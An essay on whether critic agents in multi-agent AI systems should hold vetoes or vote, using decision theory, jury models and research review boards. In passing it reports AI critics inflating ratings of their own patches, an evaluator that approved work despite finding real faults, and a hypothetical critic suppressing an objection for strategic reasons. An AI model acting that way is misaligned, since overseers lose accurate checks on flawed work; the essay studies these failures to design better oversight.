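# Veto authority and consensus voting in the oversight of AI agents, and what organisational design says about each

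## Veto, vote and consensus in a team of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a code interpreter or access to a database, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Developers often split a large task among several agents, roughly as an office would. One agent writes a plan, another produces the code or the report, and others check the result for mistakes. An agent that judges work it did not produce is called a *critic*.

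The designer of a team of AI agents has to decide how much weight each critic's verdict carries. A critic with a *veto* can block a piece of work even if every other critic approves it. In a *vote*, the system pools the verdicts, so the other critics can outvote a single objector.

The question took this form in January 2026, when Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, described a financial analysis system that their company, Isotopes AI, runs with more than 50 specialised agents. They contrast the absolute veto held by its critic agents with other systems' reliance on probabilistic consensus between models, and its hierarchical, asymmetric power structure with democratic voting among models. Both contrasts rest on an analogy with companies in which each of several auditors can halt a release.

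The paper does not test either claim directly. Its baselines are a single agent working alone and a single agent that rechecks its own answer, and no run has the same critics vote. The paper also reports no case in which one critic approved and another rejected, so we can't tell from its logs what a vote would have changed.

### Why producers do not certify their own work

In the Isotopes system, an agent that writes code cannot declare it finished, even if the code passes automated tests; only a critic can. The Isotopes paper compares this rule to the independent audit of a company's accounts. The rule has decent experimental support.

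Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software issues and rate each patch for correctness from 0 to 10. Automated tests then showed which patches worked. When the patch arrived in a fresh conversation, as material from a user, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It fell to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote it, and to 0.92 when it rated the patch one turn later. Ratings rose more for broken patches, where inflation does the most harm, than for working ones. In another test, a comment planted in the code led the model to write something insecure, and self-rating made approval five times more likely.

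The same model did well in a fresh conversation, and telling it that it had written the patch did not by itself produce the bias. So a clean context may provide much of the benefit that designers expect from a different model. It is less clear whether models also prefer text from their own family in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) collects several reasons for doubt: Roytburg and colleagues found that only about half of the previously reported cases hold up against a stricter statistical baseline, and on tasks with checkable answers, strong judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are right.

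Separating the critic from the generator does not make it strict, either. In March 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published an engineer's account of a team with one planner, one generator and one evaluator, which built whole applications over several hours. Agents that graded their own work confidently praised it even when it was mediocre. In early runs, the separate evaluator found real faults, but then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. The engineer had to revise the evaluator's prompt several times before it graded reasonably, but found this far easier than making the generator critical of its own output.

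### Four questions inside the word "hierarchy"

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues use "hierarchical" for a bundle of choices that a designer can make separately.

The producer or a manager may ignore an advisory verdict, but a binding verdict stops the work. The Isotopes critics give binding verdicts, as does Anthropic's evaluator, which grades each chunk of work on several criteria and fails it if any score falls below a fixed threshold.

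The work may need approval from one critic, a majority of critics, or all of them. Whether the verdict is binding does not determine how many approvals are needed, since a committee's majority decision can be as binding as an auditor's refusal.

A critic with a veto can block another agent's decision, while a critic with an *override* can also replace it with its own. An Isotopes critic that rejects a piece of code sends it back to the team that wrote it, which tries again under the same plan. If the critic rewrote the code itself, it would become the producer of the new version, and the ban on self-certification would require another critic to review it.

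*Escalation* means passing a dispute or a repeated failure to a higher agent or a human. In the Isotopes design, the "absolute" veto is final only among the agents. Repeated rejections go to the user, who can change the plan, and cases where critics reject for incompatible reasons go to human review.

These answers can be combined in any way. A manager agent that listens to five advisers and then decides alone is at the top of a strict hierarchy in which no adviser has a veto, while five critics who can each block work have no hierarchy among themselves. The Isotopes system is close to the second case. Its critics have equal power, since each can stop work in its own domain and none can approve it on behalf of the others. Producers have less power than critics because they have no say in whether their work passes.

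### Unanimity and individual vetoes are the same rule

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, each of *n* critics approves or rejects the work, and it passes if at least *k* approve. Blocking the work therefore takes *n* − *k* + 1 rejections. With three critics and a threshold of two, for example, it takes two rejections.

If *k* equals *n*, everyone must approve, and the number of rejections needed to block is *n* − *n* + 1, or one. Every critic therefore has a veto. Conversely, if every critic can block alone, work passes only when nobody rejects it, which means everyone approved if everyone has returned a verdict. Requiring unanimous approval and giving every critic a veto therefore produce the same outcome for every possible pattern of verdicts.

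A critic that crashes or abstains holds up work under an "all must approve" rule but lets it through under a "nobody may reject" rule, so the implementer has to decide whether a missing vote counts as approval or rejection.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues accept in passing that a veto is equivalent to a vote requiring unanimity. Under a heading that contrasts the veto with consensus voting, they explain that work advances only on unanimous approval.

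The comparison looks even stranger because the work they cite as the opposite approach, "probabilistic consensus", counts verdicts exactly as the "absolute veto" does. In *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation*, Naik (2024) had a language model write 78 exam questions with answers and passed them to three validator models, none of which saw the others' responses. A question was approved only if all three agreed, so any one validator could block it. Naik also tried requiring only two of the three to agree. Of the questions that passed, 95.6% were sound under complete agreement and 86.9% under the looser rule. Naik chose complete agreement for high-stakes use, for much the same reason as at Isotopes.

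In both systems, one objection is enough to block. They differ in what the critics look at and in what follows a refusal. Naik's validators all answer the same question, while the Isotopes critics specialise in code, charts, plans or the user's intent. Naik's system withholds a rejected question without trying again, while the Isotopes system sends rejected work back for another attempt.

So the contrast worth studying is between vetoes and rules that let some critics outvote others. The simplest is a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also gives the weighted version, in which agents with better track records or higher confidence count for more and the output with the largest total weight wins. The total behind an output *x* is

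$$W(x) = \sum_{i \,:\, v_i = x} w_i$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the output that agent *i* favours and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that agent's weight, so that the sum takes in only the agents that favour *x*.

A very large voting weight can give a critic more power than a veto does. Suppose three critics have weights 3, 1 and 1, and the larger total wins. The first critic can block work alone, but it can also pass work over the objections of the other two. To give it only a veto, the designer has to raise the threshold, say to 4 out of 5. The first critic then needs one ally to pass anything, and the other two cannot pass anything without it. This rule gives only the first critic a veto, which neither a plain majority nor unanimity can do.

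Some systems combine a veto with majority voting. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), a study of automated grading for legal answers, tested a jury of three models that gave each point of an answer a colour label. In the best of the four variants, each judge had a veto in the form of a red label, which prevailed even if the other two disagreed, and the majority decided everything else.

### What "consensus" refers to

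Much of the confusion comes from the word "consensus", which has several meanings. In Naik's paper it means that every validator gives the same answer. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* calls the winner of the weighted vote above the "weighted consensus", although agents holding almost half the weight may have favoured something else. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (2025) describes some systems that declare consensus after a majority vote and others that wait for more than two thirds of the agents to agree, a threshold from the theory of computer networks with faulty members.

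Other researchers use "consensus" only for the outcome of a discussion. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) treats voting-based and consensus-based protocols as separate families. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) adds that a real consensus has to be stable, because a majority may dissolve as the agents keep refining their answers.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues use "consensus" both for something they reject and for something they require. They write that decisions follow a strict hierarchy, "never horizontal consensus". Yet their account of coherence requires "consensus among stakeholders with veto authority", their evaluation has a heading about errors detected through consensus, and "multi-model consensus" is one of the paper's keywords. They reject letting a majority overrule a critic who has found a problem, and they build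 a system in which everyone must agree.

In most of these uses, "consensus" means agreement that agents reach by discussion or by pooling their verdicts. This definition leaves out how many agents must agree, so anyone who specifies a system has to add that. Otherwise, "the critics reached consensus" could describe a rule that lets one critic stop the work or a rule that lets the work proceed even if two critics object.

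### Two kinds of error, and the Swiss cheese model

A spam filter can make the same two mistakes as a critic. A *false acceptance* lets something bad through, such as an advertisement for fake watches that reaches the inbox. A *false rejection* blocks something good, such as an invitation to a job interview that ends up in the junk folder. If you add a second filter and let either one discard a message, less spam gets through but more invitations are lost. Requiring both filters to agree before discarding a message has the opposite effect.

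The same holds for critics under any *k*-of-*n* rule. Work that all the critics approve would also have passed under a lower threshold. For a given set of verdicts, raising the threshold can therefore only remove false acceptances and add false rejections. In Naik's test of complete agreement, only 2 faulty questions passed, but the rule also rejected many sound ones. The paper's table lists 19 false rejections, but 57 of the 78 questions were sound and 43 of those passed, which leaves 14. Two rows of the table seem to have been swapped.

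Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Missing an interview because of a spam filter is worse than glancing at some spam, but a wrong figure in a regulatory filing is probably worse than a delayed one. If a team revises rejected work, a false rejection adds a round of revision, but the team usually keeps the work. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues could not say how often their critics wrongly rejected a draft, because production logs do not record which of the rejected drafts had been correct.

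Their argument for layers of critics comes from accident research. In *Human error*, an article for doctors, the psychologist James Reason (2000) pictured the defences of a hazardous system as slices of Swiss cheese. Some slices are devices, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are people or procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens only when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

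Redundancy appeals to builders of AI systems because it could make a reliable whole from unreliable parts. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the parts failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing.

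*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening at random and lining up by chance, which is the favourable case. Reason, however, traces many holes to "latent conditions", decisions by designers and managers that can weaken defences for years. At Chernobyl the operators switched off one safety system after another, so a single course of action opened holes in several slices. The defences in a team of AI agents can also fail together. If the plan misstates what the user wants, every critic that checks the work against the plan inherits the mistake. Critics built on similar models may also share blind spots. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that pairs of AI judges miss the same dangerous actions far more often than independent errors would allow.

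Vijayaraghavan and colleagues run critics on models from different companies than the writers' models because the layers of checking need to miss different errors. They concede that treating the layers as independent is an unproven approximation that keeps the calculation manageable.

The Swiss cheese model also assumes a veto, since each slice can stop a hazard without the others' agreement. Under a majority rule, an error that only one of three critics can see gets through even when that critic flags it. This is a fair argument for vetoes wherever critics see different things. But the model leaves out good work, so an extra slice can only help, whereas an extra critic with a veto also adds its own false rejections.

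## How many approvals to require

In the 1980s, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built a model to compare the bad projects an approval process accepts with the good ones it rejects. They were studying how firms and economies choose investments, but the model applies to anything someone must accept or reject, including a draft that a critic reviews.

### A second hurdle or a second chance

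The smallest case has two reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways to arrange them. In a *hierarchy*, the second reviewer sees only the projects that the first approves, so a project needs both approvals. In a *polyarchy*, a project that one reviewer turns down goes to the other, and either can accept it alone. A market works roughly like a polyarchy, because when one firm passes up an idea, another may take it up, whether or not it is profitable.

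Sah and Stiglitz use the statistical terms Type I error for a false rejection (rejecting a good project) and Type II error for a false acceptance (accepting a bad one). As long as the reviewers are fallible, the hierarchy makes more false rejections and the polyarchy more false acceptances.

Suppose half the projects are good, a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, and a reviewer approves a good project with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> and a bad one with probability *p*<sub>2</sub>. The polyarchy earns more if *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> is less than 1, and the hierarchy earns more if the sum is greater than 1. Roughly, if reviewers reject most projects, the rejected ones should get a second review, and if they approve most, the approved ones should.

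Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchy were more plausible for economies. With AI critics, conditions may often favour hierarchy instead. Anthropic's lenient evaluator, for example, had a high *p*<sub>2</sub>, the probability of approving bad work.

A hierarchy in this sense is only a chain of vetoes. Its members don't need to outrank one another, so the word has a narrower meaning here than in the Isotopes paper.

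### The formula for any number of critics

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the model to a committee of *n* members that accepts a project if at least *k* of them approve. They assume that the members are equally able and make their mistakes independently, which AI critics built on similar models may not do. The chance that a project passes is then

$$h_i(k,n)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p_i^{\,j}\,(1-p_i)^{\,n-j}$$

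where *i* is 1 for a good project and 2 for a bad one. Each term is the chance that exactly *j* members approve, and the sum runs over every *j* that meets the threshold.

The best threshold also depends on how common bad projects are and how much each mistake costs. Both enter through a single number, the cost-weighted odds, here written κ (Sah and Stiglitz write β):

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{share of work that is bad}}{\text{share of work that is good}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false acceptance}}{\text{cost of a false rejection}}$$

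The designer should pick the *k* that makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$L(k)=\bigl(1-h_1(k,n)\bigr)+\kappa\,h_2(k,n)$$

The first part is the share of good work that the rule blocks. The second is the share of bad work it lets through, weighted by κ. When κ equals 1, accepting everything without review would break even.

Sah and Stiglitz prove that a majority rule is best when κ is 1 and members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one. If κ is above 1 and members are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one, more than half of them should have to approve. If κ is below 1 and members are more likely to reject a good project, a smaller number is enough. When one condition favours a higher threshold and the other a lower one, the designer has to calculate the loss for each threshold.

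### Three interchangeable critics

In this example, three critics each approve good work with probability 0.9 and bad work with probability 0.3. The table gives the share of good and bad work that receives each number of approvals.

| Approvals out of three | Good work | Bad work | Good ÷ bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 34.3% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 44.1% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 24.3% | 18.9% | 1.29 |
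| 3 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 27 |

If all three must approve, only the work in the bottom row passes, which is 72.9% of the good work and 2.7% of the bad. If two approvals are enough, the row above passes as well, and the totals rise to 97.2% and 21.6%. So the loss is 0.271 + 0.027κ under the veto and 0.028 + 0.216κ under the majority rule. The veto has the lower loss only when κ is above about 1.29.

The same 1.29 appears in the last column of the table because the two rules disagree only about work that exactly two critics approve. Two approvals and a rejection are 1.29 times as common for good work as for bad. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) states the general principle that the right threshold is the smallest number of approvals at which accepting the project has a positive expected value. If κ is higher than 1.29, two approvals and a rejection are too weak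 as evidence to justify release.

The other rows show that one approval is enough when κ is below about 0.06, and that even three don't justify release when κ is above 27. Sah and Stiglitz exclude the second case by assuming that some acceptance rule is profitable, but the designer of an AI system can't assume this. With a κ of 40, these three critics aren't good enough under any rule, so the system needs better critics, more of them, or a person.

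Sah also gives a formula that finds the threshold directly, for any number of critics. Let *q* be *p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>2</sub>, which measures how much one approval counts in favour of the work, and let *r* be (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>), which does the same for a rejection. Then compute

$$K=\frac{\ln\kappa-n\ln r}{\ln(q/r)}$$

and take the smallest whole number greater than *K*, staying between 0 and *n*. For the three critics, *q* is 3 and *r* is 1/7. A κ of 1 gives a *K* of 1.92, so two approvals are enough, while a κ of 2 gives 2.15, so all three must approve.

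### Turning costs into κ

Suppose one in ten drafts of an internal summary is bad, so the odds of a bad draft are 1 to 9. A wrong figure would take a colleague an hour and a half to track down, and a needless round of revision takes half an hour. The cost ratio is therefore 3, and κ is 3/9, or about 0.33. The majority rule is better, with a loss of 0.10 against 0.28 for the veto.

If the draft is a regulatory filing, a wrong figure would take 200 hours of corrections and correspondence, while a needless revision would take two. The ratio is 100 and κ is about 11, so the loss is 0.57 under the veto and 2.43 under the majority rule. With one bad draft in ten, the two rules have equal loss when a false acceptance takes about 11.6 times as many hours as a false rejection.

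κ also depends on how often the writer agent makes mistakes. If a better writer produces one bad filing in a hundred, κ falls to about 1.0, and the majority rule comes out slightly ahead even for the filing. This is an instance of a general result in Sah and Stiglitz's paper, that the better the mix of projects, the looser the threshold should be. But a better writer's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. If the critics approve bad work half the time instead of 30%, the break-even value of κ drops from 1.29 to 0.65, and the filing needs the veto again. So a designer who upgrades the writer should measure how often the critics approve the new writer's bad work before loosening the rule.

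The harm from a false rejection depends on whether the rejected work can be revised. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a rejected project is lost, along with its profit. In a team that revises rejected work, a false rejection does much less harm, which raises κ and favours the veto, although repeated submission also gives bad work more chances to be approved.

### Reviewing in sequence

A three-level hierarchy accepts exactly the same work as a three-member committee that must be unanimous. The difference is that the committee's members all review every project, while the hierarchy stops at the first refusal. Sah and Stiglitz give the expected number of reviews in a hierarchy as

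$$\frac{1-p_i^{\,n}}{1-p_i}$$

With the three critics above, the hierarchy needs an average of 2.71 reviews for a good draft and 1.39 for a bad one, while the committee always needs three. If half the drafts are bad, the hierarchy needs nearly a third fewer reviews.

A majority vote can also stop early, since the third critic isn't needed when the first two agree. A good draft then takes 2.18 reviews on average and a bad one 2.42. If nine drafts in ten are good, the average is about 2.2 reviews per draft, against 2.6 for the hierarchy, with its chain of vetoes. The hierarchy needs fewer reviews only where a lot of the work is bad.

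Sequential review takes longer. Sah and Stiglitz note that a committee whose members work simultaneously causes the least delay, and a hierarchy causes the most. Sequential review has another drawback for a team that revises its work, which their model doesn't include. A writer whose draft fails at the first critic gets only that critic's objections, so faults the others would have spotted may not surface until later rounds.

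### Adding critics

The veto gets harder to justify as the number of interchangeable critics grows. Sah and Stiglitz show that requiring every approval is best only if

$$\kappa\ \ge\ r\,q^{\,n-1}$$

In the example, *q* is 3, so each additional critic triples the value that κ has to reach. This threshold is 1.29 for three critics, 11.6 for five and 104 for seven. It rises because a lone objection counts for less when more critics have looked at the same work and found nothing wrong.

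Adding critics can still help if approval doesn't have to be unanimous. If four out of five must approve, 91.9% of good work and 3.1% of bad work passes. This rule blocks nearly as much bad work as three critics with vetoes, but it wrongly rejects only 8% of good work instead of 27%. Giving all five a veto would let through only 0.2% of bad work, but only 59% of good work would pass.

Sah and Stiglitz find that the threshold should rise with the size of the committee, but by less than one approval for each new member. If the two kinds of error are equally likely, it should rise by about one for every two members added. They also find that in this case the best rule moves closer to a majority as reviewers become more accurate. With three reviewers who err 30% of the time in either direction, the veto is better than a majority once κ passes 2.3. If they err only 10% of the time, κ has to pass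 9.

In principle, a large enough committee makes no mistakes if the required share of approvals lies between *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub>. Requiring unanimity can't achieve this, since twenty critics with vetoes would pass only 12% of good work. Sah and Stiglitz regard the error-free committee as economically out of reach because every evaluation costs something. AI critics are comparatively cheap, so a committee of them is more likely to be limited by the errors they share.

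### When only one critic can see the error

Everything so far assumes that any critic could catch any mistake, which is not true of specialists like those at Isotopes.

Suppose only one of three critics can see an error in a draft, and this specialist misses it 30% of the time. The other two approve the draft with probability 0.9, as they would any good draft. Under majority rule, the error gets through if the specialist misses it and at least one of the others approves (0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297), or if the specialist catches it but both of the others approve (0.7 × 0.81 = 0.567). Together, these cases let through 86.4% of such errors. If each critic has a veto, all three must approve, and 24.3% get through (0.3 × 0.81).

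Good drafts pass as often as before, 97.2% of the time under the majority rule and 72.9% under the veto. If every bad draft has one error of this kind, the veto is the better rule once κ exceeds about 0.39, compared with 1.29 when the critics were interchangeable. With one bad draft in ten, that means a false acceptance need only be 3.5 times as bad as a false rejection. The internal summary, with a κ of 0.33, would still do slightly better under a majority rule, but most work with anything at stake would do better under the veto.

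Vetoes therefore suit complementary critics, who each see errors that the others can't, while votes suit interchangeable critics, who look for the same errors with the same skill. This is the best justification for the Isotopes design, but it would be a weak one for giving a veto to each of five copies of one model that all receive the same prompt.

In the specialist example, the other two vetoes stopped few extra errors. If the specialist alone decided, 30% of the errors would pass instead of 24.3%, and 90% of good work would pass instead of 72.9%. Letting the specialist decide alone is better than requiring all three approvals when κ is below 3. *Organizational Decision Making* uses a formal model to compare delegating to the expert with a single decision-maker, majority voting and averaging opinions. In the model, how well each structure performs depends on the breadth of knowledge inside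 the firm and on changes in its environment. Delegation works only if somebody knows in advance which critic to ask. When the error could be in the code, the chart or the plan, each specialist needs a veto.

Companies often divide the evaluation of a new product into technical, marketing and financial parts, and Sah warns that if each group can veto the product, the screening may be too strict for innovations. He conjectures that reviewers reject even very good unfamiliar ideas at a high rate, because such ideas are hard to explain and to compare with past cases. Almost all the large office equipment companies failed to see a market for photocopying, with Xerox the exception. Two economics journals rejected Black and Scholes's paper on option pricing before one of them published it. If three reviewers each independently approve an unusual but good idea half the time, all three approve it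 in one case out of eight, and at least one approves it in seven out of eight. Specialist vetoes are a poor fit for agents that generate hypotheses or explore designs, at least until somebody has to act on the result.

### Votes inside panels, vetoes between them

A designer with several critics in each speciality can combine the two rules. Sah and Stiglitz point out that two subcommittees that must both approve can always do at least as well as a single committee of the same total size, if the designer chooses their sizes and thresholds well.

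Suppose there are six critics with the same error rates as before. Three check the code, and the other three check whether the work matches the user's intent. Only one group can see each error.

| Rule | Good work passed | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|
| Any 4 of the 6 approve | 98.4% | 53.2% |
| 2 of 3 approve in each panel | 94.5% | 21.0% |
| All 6 approve | 53.1% | 2.0% |

Of these three rules, the panels are best for any κ between about 0.12 and 2.2. Either panel can block the work even if the other approves it unanimously, but one erratic critic can't.

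Christensen and Knudsen (2010), in *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, analyse the whole range of structures between a pure hierarchy and a pure polyarchy. They prove how to build the most reliable one from a given number of fallible people, and apply the method to a bank. Kretschmer and Jaspersen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Mediocrity*, show that the best structure may be neither the best at avoiding false acceptances nor the best at avoiding false rejections. They call this surprising, because one would expect a designer to choose the structure that best avoids the more serious error. The same is true of the three-critic example, where majority rule is the best choice over a wide range of κ even though it isn't the best at preventing either error.

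Most organisations are simple, even though complicated structures can always match simple ones. Sah and Stiglitz suggest this may be because simple structures hold up better when conditions change, though they leave the idea for later research. Their suggestion seems a sensible caution for AI teams, because a new model version can suddenly change every critic's error rates, and a complicated structure tuned to the old rates may then do worse than a simple one.

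### Do critics judge the same way under every rule?

The calculations above assume that *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> stay fixed when the threshold changes. That assumption fails if critics become more lenient or more severe when they know what effect their verdict will have.

Reviewers should sometimes adjust their standards to the structure they work in. Sah notes that a reviewer in a polyarchy ought to set a higher bar than one in a hierarchy, because nobody else will check what it accepts. By the same logic, a designer who gives every critic a veto and also prompts each one to be extremely strict makes the system stricter in two ways. But *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations* shows that if the designer can choose both the number of reviewers and the approval threshold, the best standard for each reviewer depends only on its expertise, not on the structure. The designer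 can then set the threshold according to the stakes and have the prompt ask only whether the work is sound.

More troublingly, critics may adjust their votes to the approval rule without being told to. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, make this argument about juries that must be unanimous to convict. A conviction corresponds to releasing the work, and convicting an innocent person to a false acceptance. A juror who leans towards acquittal can reason that their vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. In that case, the others have probably seen good evidence of guilt and the juror is probably mistaken, so the juror should vote to convict as well. When several jurors reason this way, a unanimous verdict no longer means that each of them found the evidence convincing, and unanimity can convict more innocent people than a majority rule would.

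An AI critic that finds a fault might similarly reason that its objection matters only if every other critic has approved, in which case the fault is probably not real.

In their 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz argue that strategic members each do best to follow their own judgment, whatever the threshold, if they are more likely than not to be right about both good and bad projects. But Sah and Stiglitz let members choose only between voting with their evidence and voting against it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors can also vote to convict regardless of the evidence, and some who see signs of innocence do so.

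In the three-critic example, suppose a critic has found a fault and assumes that the other two have approved. Two approvals and one rejection are 1.29 times as common for good work as for bad. If κ is below 1.29, releasing the work is the better choice, so a critic that cares about the team's result should keep quiet. If κ is above 1.29, it should object. The veto also becomes better than majority rule when κ passes 1.29. So when critics are equally able and agree on how serious each kind of error is, they are tempted to suppress an objection only where the designer should not have required unanimity. The temptation is stronger on juries because they are larger. With twelve members of the same ability, κ would have to exceed 25,000 before a lone dissenter should trust their own view.

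The original argument gives each juror one of two possible impressions, guilty or innocent. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, allow impressions of any strength. They still find that, as the jury grows, the chance of a mistake falls to zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes, except unanimity.

But jurors talk to each other before they vote, and this changes the result. Coughlan replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer with *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), which adds communication and mistrials to the model. Under fairly general conditions, no juror then gains by voting dishonestly if the others vote honestly, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Duggan and Martinelli explain that one straw poll is enough if each juror has only a yes-or-no impression, since the poll shows everyone the others' impressions.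 They doubt that a poll could convey the finer shades of opinion that a real trial produces.

The mistrial is the closer parallel for a team of agents. When a jury splits, the defendant may be tried again. Similarly, a veto that sends a draft back for revision isn't final, so a critic has less reason to withhold an objection.

Laboratory experiments partly support each side. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested groups of three or six people under majority rule and unanimity, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, much as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, groups convicted the innocent less often under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both findings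 by assuming that people reason strategically but make some random errors, since a few stubborn or mistaken votes to acquit are enough to block a unanimous conviction. The lower rate of false convictions is the more important finding for a designer, because it suggests that vetoes can keep reducing false acceptances even when some reviewers discount what they have seen.

Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found that subjects voted strategically even when given no figures for how reliable the evidence was. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compares juries that vote simultaneously with juries that vote one after another, and finds that people behave quite differently in the two cases, although theory predicts that unanimity has the same perverse effect in both.

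Another remedy is to change the ballot. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) study a majority rule under which each member can vote for a proposal, vote against it without blocking it, or veto it. Every member therefore holds a veto, but a proposal can pass without unanimous support. They show that this works better than the commonly used unanimity rules in a broad class of situations, because ordinary votes can pool what the members know while the veto still protects a member with a decisive objection. LeMAJ's jury of legal graders, with its red label, had a ballot of this kind.

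These experiments tested people, and it is unclear how much the results apply to AI critics. To reason like Feddersen and Pesendorfer's juror, a critic needs information that other critics exist, that one refusal blocks the work, and that the others are fairly reliable. Naik's validators worked separately, so no other validator's approval could directly sway them. A critic at the end of a chain, with two earlier approvals in its context, has most of the information it needs to reason its way to dropping an objection. A critic can also drop an objection without any strategy, as the evaluator at Anthropic did when it decided that real faults were minor. The simplest precaution is to leave the other verdicts and the approval rule out of each critic's prompt, and to measure *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> with the same prompt the critic will have in practice.

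## What research review boards show about formal refusal

In the United States, most medical research on people cannot begin until a committee called an *institutional review board* approves the plan. The board reviews the risks to subjects, how researchers will recruit them, and the information in the consent form. Boards have held this veto for decades, long enough for researchers to study how they use it.

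### A majority inside a veto

Part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives the boards their powers over research that the federal government supports. Section 109 lets a board approve a study, require changes or disapprove it. Under section 108, a majority of the members must attend the meeting and a majority of those present must approve the study, so one dissenting member cannot stop it.

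A refusal by the whole board is much harder to get around. Section 112, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, lets university or hospital officials reject a study the board has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same rule for the research it regulates, in the eCFR's *Review by institution*. Under Section 113, the board can also suspend or end its approval after a study has started if the researchers ignore its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

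A research review board decides by majority vote, and officials at its institution cannot approve a study the board has refused. The officials can also refuse a study the board has approved, and the board cannot override them. Sah and Stiglitz would call this arrangement a hierarchy with a committee as its first reviewer. A team of AI agents could copy it by letting three code critics vote and barring the manager agent from releasing anything they refuse.

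A study needs approval from a majority of the members present, so absences can lower the number of approvals required. A board of nine can meet with five members present, and three approvals then pass a study. If two of the five abstain, the other three must all approve, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the board's chair or an experienced member can review a study alone if it carries no more than minimal risk. That reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can disapprove it, and it must meet to do so.

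In the 1970s, Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum surveyed review boards at 61 institutions. Two thirds accepted majority approval and a quarter required unanimity, according to the National Academies Press' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. The choice of rule may have made little difference, since the board at one teaching hospital was unanimous in 97% of cases in a 1984 study.

### Boards seldom refuse outright

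The same hospital board considered 168 new studies in a year and disapproved none. It approved 92% of them, most with comments, and deferred 13. Researchers resubmitted nine of the 13, all of which the board approved, and dropped the other four. The board exercised its authority almost entirely by demanding changes, backed by its power to veto a study.

It is less clear that the changes helped. In the 1970s survey, boards altered half of all projects or asked for more information about them. They most often changed the consent forms and procedures, but the revised forms were, on average, no more readable or complete than the originals. A critic agent that sends back half of what it sees may improve the work just as little, so a count of its rejections isn't evidence that it catches errors.

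Even a rarely used veto might deter researchers from proposing studies they expect the board to refuse. None of these figures can measure that effect, because those studies never reach a board.

### One study, many boards

In the most direct test of whether boards catch errors, published in 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three research plans to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 boards reviewed them. Each plan had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies Press summary, a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. The boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently but did not consistently identify the specific deficiencies.

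The chair of one of these boards replied that judging scientific design was not a board's job. This dispute never really ended. *Flying Blind*, an article on how boards assess scientific value, lists ensuring sufficient scientific merit as one of a board's duties, but reports that members interviewed in several studies do not check it systematically. Some ignore the duty, and others feel unqualified. A board will not catch an error by vote or by veto if every reviewer thinks it is someone else's responsibility.

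The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later ran a similar test on three boards. Two rejected the planted study in scathing terms, but the third, a company called Coast IRB, approved it unanimously.

Other comparisons follow real studies through several boards. Nobody planted errors in these studies, so the comparisons can show that boards disagree but not which board was right. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) compares 16 boards that reviewed the same plan for a trial of ventilator settings. The consent forms they approved ranged from an eighth-grade reading level to above high-school level. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed a quality improvement study through review by 14 boards. Twelve approved it by the quick route and two took it to a full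 meeting. Eleven sites required documented consent. Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns* describes a study that one board considered too risky to join and another approved by the quick route.

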